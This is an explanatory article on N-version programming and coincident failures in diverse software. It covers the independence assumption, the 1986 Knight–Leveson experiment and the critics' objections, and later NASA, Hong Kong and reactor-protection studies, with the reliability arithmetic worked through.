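# N-version programming and coincident failures in diverse software

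## What N-version programming is and what it promised

N-version programming is a way of building software that keeps working when part of it contains a mistake. Several teams write complete programs, called versions, to the same specification without consulting each other. N is the number of versions, in practice two, three or four. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a component called the voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority result. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen set out the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1977 and 1978, and builders of airliners, railway signalling and reactor protection systems have since adopted forms of it. How much the method improves reliability depends on how often the versions fail on the same input.

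### Why copies do not help

The idea came from hardware. In triple modular redundancy, engineers build three copies of a unit and use a majority vote to mask the failure of any one of them. This suits parts that fail through wear or accident, because three copies of a sound design seldom fail at the same moment. Software does not wear out. All its failures come from mistakes people made in specifying, writing or building it, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, therefore requires each program in a redundant set to be developed separately.

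The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows what can happen when a backup runs the same software as the system it backs up. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, to measure its attitude and movement. Their hardware and software were identical. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software in each unit tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, and the number was too large to fit. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so both did. According to the official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the standby unit had stopped one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active one, so the flight computer had nothing to switch to. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The inquiry blamed the shutdown rule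 on the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures.

A second team's program might well have protected that conversion. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the units, so any team working from that specification would have lacked this information too.

### The procedure

The specification is written first. It must state completely what the program has to do but say as little as possible about how, since a hint about method pushes all the teams towards one solution. It also defines things a single program would not need, including the cross-check points where every version outputs named results for comparison, the rule for comparing them, and what the system should do if there is no agreement.

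Separate teams then write the versions. Avizienis describes rules that bar the teams from contacting each other. A coordinating team answers their questions in writing and keeps the messages so that, if two versions share a mistake, it can look for the "fault leak" that caused it. The leak could be a casual conversation, a flawed manual or a compiler bug. The coordinators may also require the teams to use different algorithms, languages or tools. Each version must pass an acceptance test before it joins the set.

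The versions run in parallel, each in its own channel, which consists of the software and usually a separate computer. A supervising program called the execution environment gives all the versions the same inputs, synchronizes them and enforces time limits. At each cross-check point, the voter checks for a consensus, allowing a stated tolerance between numbers and ignoring cosmetic differences such as extra spaces in text. The environment can also repair a version that disagrees with the others by replacing its internal state with the one they share. If the majority has the same wrong state, this repair can overwrite a correct one. The environment may itself have faults, so Avizienis considered writing several versions of it too, but then suggested that carefully verifying a single small one might be more practical.

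With only two versions, a system can detect that their outputs differ but can't tell which is wrong. Designers therefore use pairs where a safe state exists, such as a stopped train or a shut-down reactor, and the system goes to that state whenever the outputs differ. With three versions, the system can keep running by using the output that two of them agree on.

Recovery blocks and N self-checking programming also use multiple versions of a program. Recovery blocks, which grew out of work that Brian Randell began at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1970, try the versions one after another. An acceptance test checks the first version's result. If the result fails, the system restores its earlier state and runs the next version. The method depends on the acceptance test, which has to be written for each application and may itself be wrong, whereas a voter needs little knowledge of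 what the versions compute. N self-checking programming falls between N-version programming and recovery blocks. The versions run at the same time, and each has its own test or a partner for comparison, so that a working unit can take over from one that fails its check.

### Demands, faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is a wrong result on a particular occasion. Most of the time a fault has no effect. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) defines the terms needed to describe how much a fault matters.

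A demand is one situation that the software has to handle. For a reactor protection system it is a whole episode, a sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors read at regular intervals. The demand profile gives the probability of each demand in use. A faulty program is, in principle, entirely predictable: if it failed on a demand once, it will fail on that demand every time until someone removes the fault. The randomness lies in the demands, because nobody knows which one will come next. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the profile, and for a single program it equals the sum of the probabilities of all the demands that the program gets wrong. (For software in continuous control, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers use a rate of failure per hour instead.)

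Suppose a boiler's software must shut off the burner when the pressure gets too high. Only five demands can arise, and three teams have each written a version of the software.

| Demand | Probability | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pressure rise | 0.700 | correct | correct | correct |
| Fast pressure rise | 0.250 | correct | correct | correct |
| Rise with one sensor dead | 0.048 | correct | correct | correct |
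| Rise during a restart | 0.001 | fails | fails | correct |
| Rise while an operator changes the limit | 0.001 | correct | correct | fails |

Versions A, B and C each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, and the boiler shuts down if either of the two installed versions calls for it. A system with A and C never fails, because they never fail on the same demand. A system with A and B has a pfd of 0.001, no better than one version alone, because they fail on exactly the same demands. A coincident failure occurs when two versions fail on the same demand, and it can happen even when their faults are different. For example, one programmer may have forgotten to clear a timer at restart while the other read the sensors too early.

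The figures also apply only to this boiler and this profile. At a plant that restarts its boiler often enough for the restart demand to have a probability of 0.02, version A has a pfd of 0.02 with the same code.

### The arithmetic of independence

Nobody who commissions two versions can draw up such a table, because the faults are unknown. The tempting course is to multiply. If the failures of two versions are statistically independent, the chance that both fail on a random demand is the product of their separate chances:

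P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

So if their failures were independent, two programs of a quality that a good team can reach and testers can confirm with several thousand demands would make a system that fails once in a million demands. Multiplying the failure probabilities looked attractive because confirming that figure directly would take millions of tests.

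In general, P(A and B fail) equals P(A fails) multiplied by the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. Independence means that this second factor stays at 0.001, so a failure of A does not make a failure of B any more likely. If B instead fails on one in ten of the demands on which A fails, the pair has a pfd of 0.0001, which is ten times better than a single version but a hundred times worse than independence would give.

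A system of this kind is a 1-out-of-2 system: it works if either channel works. A 2-out-of-3 system works if a majority works, so it fails when two or three of its channels fail together. With independent failures and a pfd of p for each version, that gives

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = p²(3 − 2p)

For p = 0.001 the result is about 0.000003, three times worse than the pair. Designers accept this because a 2-out-of-3 arrangement causes fewer false alarms. If each channel of the boiler system has one chance in a thousand of cutting the burner needlessly on a given day, a 1-out-of-2 arrangement does so on about two days in a thousand, while a 2-out-of-3 arrangement, again assuming independence, does so on about three days in a million. An aircraft in flight also cannot be made safe by shutting it down.

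By the formula, voting gives no gain when p is one half and makes failure more likely when p is higher. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, note the same limit for triple hardware, where redundancy helps only if the components are already fairly reliable. They say that if versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is roughly proportional to the Nth power of a version's failure probability. Strictly, that holds for a system that fails only when all N versions fail. With majority voting, the system's failure probability is roughly proportional to only the square of a version's failure probability for three versions, and the cube for five.

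*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) uses the same expression, with p standing for the chance that a version has no faults. If nine versions in ten are fault-free, 97% of randomly chosen triples have a fault-free majority, and 99% of pairs have at least one fault-free member. The calculation shows a benefit from diversity even though it assumes the worst case, in which any two faulty versions fail together rather than independently. It is hard to apply in practice because one has to know how often teams produce fault-free programs.

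### When correct versions disagree

Voting relies on correct versions giving matching outputs, which they do not always do. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so two correct programs that carry out a calculation in a different order can differ in the last digits. In an early trial at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina, such differences made versions appear to have failed. Knight and Leveson, who reused the trial's problem, gave all their programmers the same routine for comparing real numbers.

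A tolerance in the voter handles such differences when the output is a number. The consistent comparison problem is harder, and arises when the specification tells a program to compare a computed number with a limit and act on the result. The textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* attributes it to finite precision and the different paths that versions take through a calculation. Suppose the boiler software must cut the burner if pressure exceeds 150 bar and temperature exceeds 400 degrees, open a relief valve if only the pressure is too high, and reduce the fuel if only the temperature is. The true values lie almost exactly on both limits. One version computes 150.00001 and 400.00001 and cuts the burner. Another gets 150.00001 and 399.99999 and opens the valve. The third gets 149.99999 and 400.00001 and reduces the fuel. All three calculations are correct to within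 any reasonable tolerance, but the voter receives three different commands and finds no majority.

Rounding before the comparison does not solve the problem, because two close values on either side of a rounding boundary round to different numbers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that consistency cannot be guaranteed when versions make decisions on finite-precision results. The versions could exchange values and agree on one before each comparison, but then the specification has to dictate the intermediate steps of the calculation, and the teams lose some of the freedom that was meant to make their programs different.

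### The conjecture and the savings

People proposed checking one calculation against another long before software existed. Avizienis traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner, who recommended in 1834 that separate "computers", then a word for people who calculate, do the same work, preferably by different methods. Charles Babbage wrote in 1837 of arranging a complicated formula in two distinct ways for his calculating engine, each with its own set of cards, and trusting the answers if they agreed. The UCLA work began in 1975 under the name "redundant programming". Its first detailed results, from sets of 27 and 16 programs, appeared in 1977 and 1978.

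The later argument centred on the "fundamental conjecture" in Avizienis and Chen's 1977 paper that "the independence of programming efforts will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. Independence here means that the teams do not talk to each other. Bishop calls it a much stronger assumption that the resulting programs fail independently in the statistical sense. The two ideas were easy to confuse, and in 1985 Avizienis himself wrote of the hypothesis that errors in the versions' results are "uncorrelated". Knight and Leveson quote that passage among others in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, and object that a "low probability" of similar errors, with no number attached, cannot be tested, whereas statistical independence can.

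N versions cost around N times as much to write as one, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, so advocates looked for savings in testing. In 1984 Avizienis suggested that versions which had not gone through the usual verification might be combined into a highly reliable system, cutting cost while raising reliability. By 1990 he also expected faster release and more competition, since small firms in scattered places could each supply a version. Others proposed avoiding one of the most expensive parts of testing, working out the right answer for every test case, by running huge numbers of cases on two versions and checking only those where the outputs differed. Another proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

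All these savings depend on versions rarely sharing a wrong answer. Comparing two programs' outputs cannot reveal errors they have in common, and Knight and Leveson found that two earlier experiments had counted agreement as correctness. Before running their own test of whether separately written programs fail independently, published in 1986, they suspected that people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places even when they work apart, for instance at boundary conditions. If they were right, the one-in-a-million figure was unfounded, and cheaper testing carried a risk that nobody had measured.

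## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, measured the risk of coincident failures in 1984. They collected 27 programs that students had written separately to one specification, ran every program on the same million inputs, and counted the inputs on which more than one program failed. They found 1,255 such inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126.

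The result appeared at a conference in 1985 and in a journal in January 1986. Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized it in papers and talks. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Some evidence against independence already existed. Kelly and Avizienis had found 21 related faults in an experiment at UCLA, and J. R. Taylor had reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe. But nobody had designed a study that could measure how often versions fail together. Knight and Leveson designed their experiment around a rigorous test of independence.

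### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The problem came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar echoes, up to 100 points on a plane, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether any two consecutive points are further apart than a given length, whether any three consecutive points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius, and whether any three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area. A 15-by-15 input table specifies which pairs of conditions to join with AND, which to join with OR and which to ignore. The program writes the results into a second table of the same size, reduces each row to a single true or false, and launches only if all fifteen are true. Each input therefore produces 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 true-or-false results, counting the second table, the row results and the launch decision.

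Nine of the versions came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, all written in Pascal. Of the 26 students who filled in a questionnaire, fourteen were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Most had only a few months of programming work experience. On average they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and 27 debugging. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any textbook, since separate companies writing versions might well use the same one. Students sent questions and received answers by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer.

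Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because using the same set would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson judged the versions' outputs by comparing them with those of a "gold" program, which had run on several million test cases in the earlier trial at the Research Triangle Institute. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's, or if it triggered an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. If only the gold program had been wrong on a test, nearly all the versions would have seemed to fail it, but no more than eight ever failed the same test.

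The tests ran intermittently on fifteen computers from May to September 1984. Each input represented an unusual radar event. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such events, at one every ten minutes, would represent about twenty years of use.

### Results of the million tests

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, which is just under 1%. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed, with a median guess of 95% reliability.

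The number of coincident failures was surprising. The table below compares the observed counts from the 1986 paper with the expected counts, calculated from the versions' individual failure rates.

| Versions failing on the same test | Tests observed | Tests expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 73 | under 0.0001 |
| 6 | 32 | under 0.0001 |
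| 7 | 12 | under 0.0001 |
| 8 | 2 | under 0.0001 |

Double failures were about four times as common as they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Three or more versions failed together on 704 tests, which would almost never have happened under independence.

All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so shared bad habits learned at one university seem unlikely to explain them. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those tests. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together about 0.3 times in a million tests.

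### The test of independence

Some coincidences happen by chance, so Knight and Leveson had to work out how many to expect. Write p₁ to p₂₇ for the versions' separate probabilities of failing on a random test. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one version fails, P₁, is the sum over all versions of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). Whatever is left over is the probability that two or more fail:

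P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

In n tests, the number K of tests with more than one failure then follows a binomial distribution with mean n × P_more. For large n the statistic

z = (K − n × P_more) / √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more))

gives the distance between the observed count and the expected one in standard deviations. Had the model been right, z would have exceeded 2.33 only once in a hundred experiments. With n = 1,000,000 and K = 1,255, it came to 100.51.

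That value corresponds to about 126 expected coincidences with a standard deviation of about 11. Shape of Code repeated the calculation from the failure counts and got 127. It also notes that the normal approximation behind z is unreliable when probabilities are close to zero, and that exact methods are now easy to run. The approximation makes no difference here, because the observed count is ten times the expected one. The rates p₁ to p₂₇ are estimated from the same tests, which could shift the expected count by a few per cent, but that is also too little to matter.

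### What a vote would have gained

The z statistic rules out chance as the explanation for the coincident failures, but it does not measure how much they reduce reliability. The 1986 paper does not give average failures for pairs or triples of versions, but they can be calculated from its counts. A test on which k versions fail contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs that fail together. Over the million tests, this adds up to 4,550 pair failures, or about 13 for each of the 351 possible pairs of the 27 versions. The same kind of count over the 2,925 possible triples gives the average for a majority vote.

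| System, averaged over all possible choices | Failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | – |
| Two versions (1-out-of-2) | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three versions (2-out-of-3) | 37 | 1.1 |

As pfds, these are 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ for one version, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for a pair and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a triple. The average triple failed 19 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed over 600 times less often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) got the same ratio from the experiment's data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. By the earlier formula, once one version has failed on a test, the chance that another also fails on it is about 1.8%, compared with 0.07% on an ordinary test.

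So voting helped a great deal, but assuming independence gave a very bad estimate of how much. The factor of 19 depends on the set of versions, though. Version 22 produced half of all the failures in the experiment. Only 1,255 tests had more than one failure, so at least 8,401 of its 9,656 failures happened when every other version was right, and voting masks those failures best. Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst versions one by one to imitate a better development process. The gain fell to 11 without version 22 and was 7 without the worst four, then rose unevenly to 47 without the worst nine. Data from a later NASA experiment showed the opposite trend, with smaller gains for better versions.

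Averages also hide the differences between particular combinations. Any triple with two of the six failure-free versions never failed. The pair of versions 8 and 20 failed 323 times, as often as version 8 alone, so adding version 20 would not have helped. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues warn that some triples were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A vote among all 27 versions would have been right every time, since at least 19 were correct on every test, but 27 versions would be too expensive in practice.

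### Why the versions failed together

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The number of faults in a program was a poor guide to its reliability. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times.

Some of the other faults were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's return value on one path, so the function returned whatever happened to be in memory, causing 607 failures in a million tests. Another passed the y-coordinate of the wrong point to a function, which caused only 1,297 failures even though the program mostly handles points.

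The shared faults were mostly more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison routine that everyone had to use compared only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes as the angle does. For example, angles of 3.14109 and 3.14079 radians differ at six digits, but both cosines round to −1.00000, so a program that compares cosines treats the angles as equal. Although the four versions shared this fault, and it made each of them fail between 71 and 206 times, it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests.

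Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. Three points are in line when the angle at one of them is zero, with the other two on the same side, or 180 degrees, with the other two on opposite sides. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the surrounding algorithms differed, but all 37 failures came on inputs where the first version also failed. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the missing angle to a poor understanding of geometry, and did not blame the specification for either.

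Some programs' shared failures were harder to explain because their faults looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, concluded that certain special inputs cause trouble at several points in a solution. Suppose the program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle. One programmer calculates the circle that passes through all three, which involves dividing by the area of their triangle, and forgets that the area is zero when the points are in line. Another handles straight lines separately, but the routine that detects them misses the 180-degree case. The two pieces of code have nothing in common, so looking for matching faults in the source code would not reveal that both programs give a wrong answer when three points lie in a row.

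The students' accounts fit this explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Eckhardt and Lee later built a probability model around the idea that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Another possible reason why so many of the surviving faults were shared is that compilers and testing may catch individual slips but miss common misconceptions. Brilliant and colleagues also judged that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce coincident failures.

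### The objections and the reply

The critics argued that a better process would have produced different counts, but none of them said that the reported counts were wrong. Avizienis and Lyu conjectured in 1988 that a rigorous application of the UCLA method would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

Avizienis repeated the charge in 1990. He described the work as a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers", said that the papers documented neither rules of isolation nor a communication protocol, and objected to the word "experiment" because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed UCLA's own published definition of N-version programming, which was to write N versions independently. They were right about isolation, since the 1986 paper describes both the ban on discussion and the use of electronic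 mail, and some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart. But the paper describes nothing like UCLA's coordinating team or formal reviews, and the experiment cannot show whether those would have helped. A NASA experiment whose teams used a method close to UCLA's gave better evidence, and its researchers, Kelly among them, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. The specification was in print for others to repeat the experiment, and in 2026 another group did so with AI coding agents.

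Joseph argued that the programs were of low quality and that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for critical software. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 contradicts the first claim, since it was much lower than any that UCLA had published. Kelly's versions, for example, had failed on 27% of their test cases, although Knight and Leveson conceded that those cases may have been chosen to be difficult. They also explained that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 cases were meant only to confirm that a version was fit for the experiment.

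Joseph still had a point about testing. A program that fails on 1% of inputs, as version 22 did, has about one chance in seven of passing 200 random cases, and a longer test would almost certainly have caught it. By the figures of Littlewood and colleagues, the average triple fails about 1.5 times in a million without the nine worst versions, instead of 37, while independence would give roughly 0.015. Stricter testing would have made the triples far more reliable, but they would still have failed about a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Knight and Leveson cited a separate study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, with eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They thought this natural, since people who write test cases may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

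Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. He argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors at the same time, because otherwise the voter finds no majority and outputs nothing. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has failed if it produces no output when one is needed, and that by Joseph's standard a program that stopped every time it ran would be perfectly reliable. Joseph's definition suits a system that can go to a safe state when outputs differ, but not an aircraft in flight.

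Kelly made the narrower complaint that Knight and Leveson had voted on all 241 results as a single block, so that one wrong entry counted as a failure of the whole output. They repeated the vote entry by entry and got identical results. The counts are still strict in another way, because a version could get an intermediate entry wrong and still make the right launch decision, and the 1986 tables do not separate these errors from wrong launch decisions.

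Avizienis and Lyu thought the problem was too small to leave room for diversity. Its specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 for UCLA's own six-version experiment with an automatic landing program for an airliner. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were small by industrial standards. Their versions averaged 554 lines, and UCLA's Pascal version had 1,288. The UCLA specification was long because it contained design detail, fixing the algorithms for basic operations and requiring the versions to output intermediate values for comparison. The UCLA team had written that both features limited diversity. This is a strong answer, since Avizienis's own rule was to leave the "how" out of a specification. Knight and Leveson had less support for their claim that their own versions were very different from one another. They offered it as an informal opinion, and no measure of diversity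 existed to check it.

The data do least to resolve the objection that the programmers were students. UCLA's programmers were students too, though they worked in pairs and were paid a salary for twelve weeks. Knight and Leveson noted that an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student with none, but this is only one case. Shape of Code observes that later experiments with human programmers had much lower error rates, and takes this as a sign that the use of students caused the high rate in 1986. Even so, a lower error rate would not by itself mean that the remaining errors are independent.

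The critics' last argument was that UCLA's landing-program experiment had produced a different result. Only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and one more among the five that later testing uncovered. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults, whereas a voter compares outputs. They had found versions with different faults failing together, so a shortage of identical faults is weak evidence that versions fail independently. UCLA had published no failure rates for these programs and had not tested independence.

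The UCLA test, which used 1,000 inputs, was also too short to detect the effect. Pairs of programs in the Knight–Leveson set failed together on an average of 13 inputs in a million. At that rate, six programs drawn at random from the set and run on 1,000 inputs would have no coincident failures at least four times out of five. UCLA's result is therefore compatible with programs as dependent as Knight and Leveson's.

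### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded in 1986 only that failures were not independent for this particular problem, as they insisted in their reply. They wrote that the result might or might not extend to other programs and called for more experiments. They did not conclude that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. In the 1986 paper, they suggested that a system could reach the required reliability with more versions if its designers predict its reliability with a model that allows for coincident failures.

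The paper's recommendation on practical use differs between versions. One version recommends that the use of N-version programming in crucial systems "should be deferred until further evidence is available". The journal version, which Knight and Leveson quoted in 1990, applies this only if the reliability analysis has assumed independent failures. This condition narrows the advice from all crucial systems to those whose reliability was calculated on that unsound assumption.

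Engineers who build redundant hardware look for ways several units could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on separate designs to differ by luck. Knight and Leveson also suggested that software might need an equivalent technique, which they expected would not be simple.

By 1990 Knight and Leveson were writing more sharply. They said that N-version programming would not be their first choice for increasing reliability, and that apart from the study by Shimeall and Leveson no university experiment had compared it with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification. They objected most to the claim that it could deliver ultra-high reliability. The US Federal Aviation Administration required failures of critical systems in airliners to be "extremely improbable", which in practice meant no more than one in a billion hours of operation. Knight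 and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee such a rate, and that the only evidence they knew of was counterexamples.

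## Other experiments with human programmers, and what diversity costs

Knight and Leveson called for more experiments because one result on one problem could not show how much extra versions help in general. Several groups had started before them, and others followed. On average, the groups' multi-version systems failed less often than single programs, by factors ranging from less than two to several hundred.

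### The university experiments

In 1990 Knight and Leveson compared their results with those of the other main university experiments. The failure rates for three versions are averages under majority voting.

| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | Failure rate, one version | Failure rate, three versions | Independent failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Avizienis, 1978 | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 | not tested |
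| Kelly and Avizienis, 1983 | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | rejected |
| UCLA–Honeywell, 1987 | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | not tested |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | rejected |

Kelly and Avizienis varied the specification. They wrote it in English, in the program design language PDL and in the formal notation OBJ, and obtained 18 programs. Voting barely helped because the versions failed on 27% of inputs. Even if the failures were independent, the formula p²(3 − 2p) would give a failure rate of 0.18, close to the 0.20 they measured. Bishop concluded from this and similar experiments that fairly formal notations reduce the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities. He was less sure about routinely using several specifications, since they might not be equivalent.

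In the UCLA–Honeywell experiment, six teams wrote the airliner landing program in six different languages. Bishop reports two shared faults related to the specification, one caused by illegible text and the other by a team's failure to act on a correction. The researchers tightened their procedure, and Lyu and He then ran a flight-control experiment with the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell. Its teams asked 11 questions each about the specification, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment. After the first acceptance test, the average triple failed 13 times less often than the average version, or 58 times less often if the voter also corrected the versions' errors. After a second test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. These results are the best support for Avizienis's claim that a disciplined process produces better versions. But the 13-fold gain from voting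 alone was no larger than the 19-fold gain in Knight and Leveson's data.

### The NASA experiment and its repeat in Hong Kong

According to Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified the 20 NASA versions. The program calculates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors mounted on four triangular faces, and must detect and ignore faulty sensors. The tests covered six situations, which differed in how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the test. Littlewood and colleagues give the failure rates for each situation, shown here per million tests. The last column applies the formula for independent failures to the average version.

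| Sensors already failed | Another fails during test | One version | Three versions | Gain | Three versions, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 122 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 2,460 |

In the two situations where single versions failed most, triples failed about as often as independence predicts. In the other four, they failed 200 to 4,000 times more often than predicted.

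This spread helps explain why published figures for the overall gain disagree. Bishop puts it at 4, which fits the situations with few failures, while Knight and Leveson's averages imply 30. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, give 80 to 330, but they use a single-version failure rate of 0.069, more than ten times Knight and Leveson's 0.006. With a rate of 0.006, their range would be about 7 to 29.

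In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) tested pairs of the NASA versions for independence and traced the failures to the programmers' misconceptions. The program makes six comparisons between the faces to find a faulty sensor. Five versions from three universities mishandled the case in which four of the six comparisons failed, mostly because their programmers had not expected it.

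Walker and Caglayan list 14 pairs of versions whose dependent failures they traced to related misconceptions, and 17 pairs whose mistakes were unrelated. For example, one team used the wrong coordinate system to isolate faulty sensors, and another assumed that a small rotation leaves a vector's components unchanged. Both mistakes cause failures when the sensors are badly misaligned. Related mistakes also didn't always make versions fail together. Two versions left the same output uninitialized, but on different inputs, so they never failed together because of it. Working at different universities did little to prevent related mistakes, and the versions from North Carolina State University were the only exception.

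In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same program from a corrected specification. Thirty versions passed all 100,000 random tests, and the other four failed between 2 and 2,760 times. Only 57 tests made two versions fail together, and none made three or more fail. Cai and colleagues credit the stable specification, better training and a cleaner procedure for these results.

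They conclude that three versions are 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one, but their calculation contains an error. They treat a triple as 11 times more reliable than a pair because they spread the 57 coincident failures over the 5,984 possible triples instead of the 561 possible pairs. But a pair that fails together defeats the vote in all 32 triples that contain it. A 2-out-of-3 system therefore fails about three times as often as a 1-out-of-2 system, as it did in Knight and Leveson's data. Correcting the error gives a range of about 30 to 670, and a direct count gives about 460.

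The total of 57 coincident failures is close to the 63 expected if the versions failed independently at their separate rates, but the individual pairs do not fit that assumption. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times instead of the expected 8. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, although 17 coincidences were expected. Version 29 failed only in exceptional situations, and version 22 failed mostly outside them.

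### Professional programmers

In an experiment that Tom Anderson and colleagues published in 1985, professional programmers built a command and control system to normal commercial standards, using recovery blocks with two versions. Littlewood and colleagues report that the second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures, and van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, cites a later paper that gives 74%. The system therefore failed between a quarter and a third as often as the first version alone. Professionals were too expensive for the experimenters to commission enough versions for a statistical analysis.

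Experiments on nuclear reactor protection software showed the same limit. At the Karlsruhe research centre in Germany, three teams wrote a shutdown program in three languages. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing, which had removed most of the coding mistakes.

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) had experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland write a simple reactor protection program. The researchers compared the finished programs and found that every fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, not from a design mistake. Five of these faults occurred in only one version and two in two versions, so the teams had usually read the unclear passages differently.

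A follow-up project, STEM, measured how strongly individual faults depended on each other. The researchers rebuilt the PODS programs so that they could switch each fault on separately. For each pair of faults, they calculated a dependency factor:

D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

Independent failures would give D = 1, but the measured values ranged from far below 1 to far above it. Where D was far below 1, a faulty function in one program always output 1 when it failed, while its counterpart in the other program always output 0. One of those values is correct on any demand, so the two functions could not both be wrong at once.

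Some pairs had similarly high values of D, although their faults had little in common. Bishop and his colleagues traced these values to error masking. Suppose each program combines several conditions with OR and calculates one of them incorrectly on some demands. The error changes the output only when all the other conditions are false, which happens with probability P₀. If the internal errors occur independently with probabilities a and b, the programs fail with probabilities a × P₀ and b × P₀, and fail together with probability a × b × P₀. The dependency factor is therefore about 1/P₀, whatever a and b are. If the other conditions are all false on one demand in fifty, the programs fail together about fifty times more often than they would if their failures were independent.

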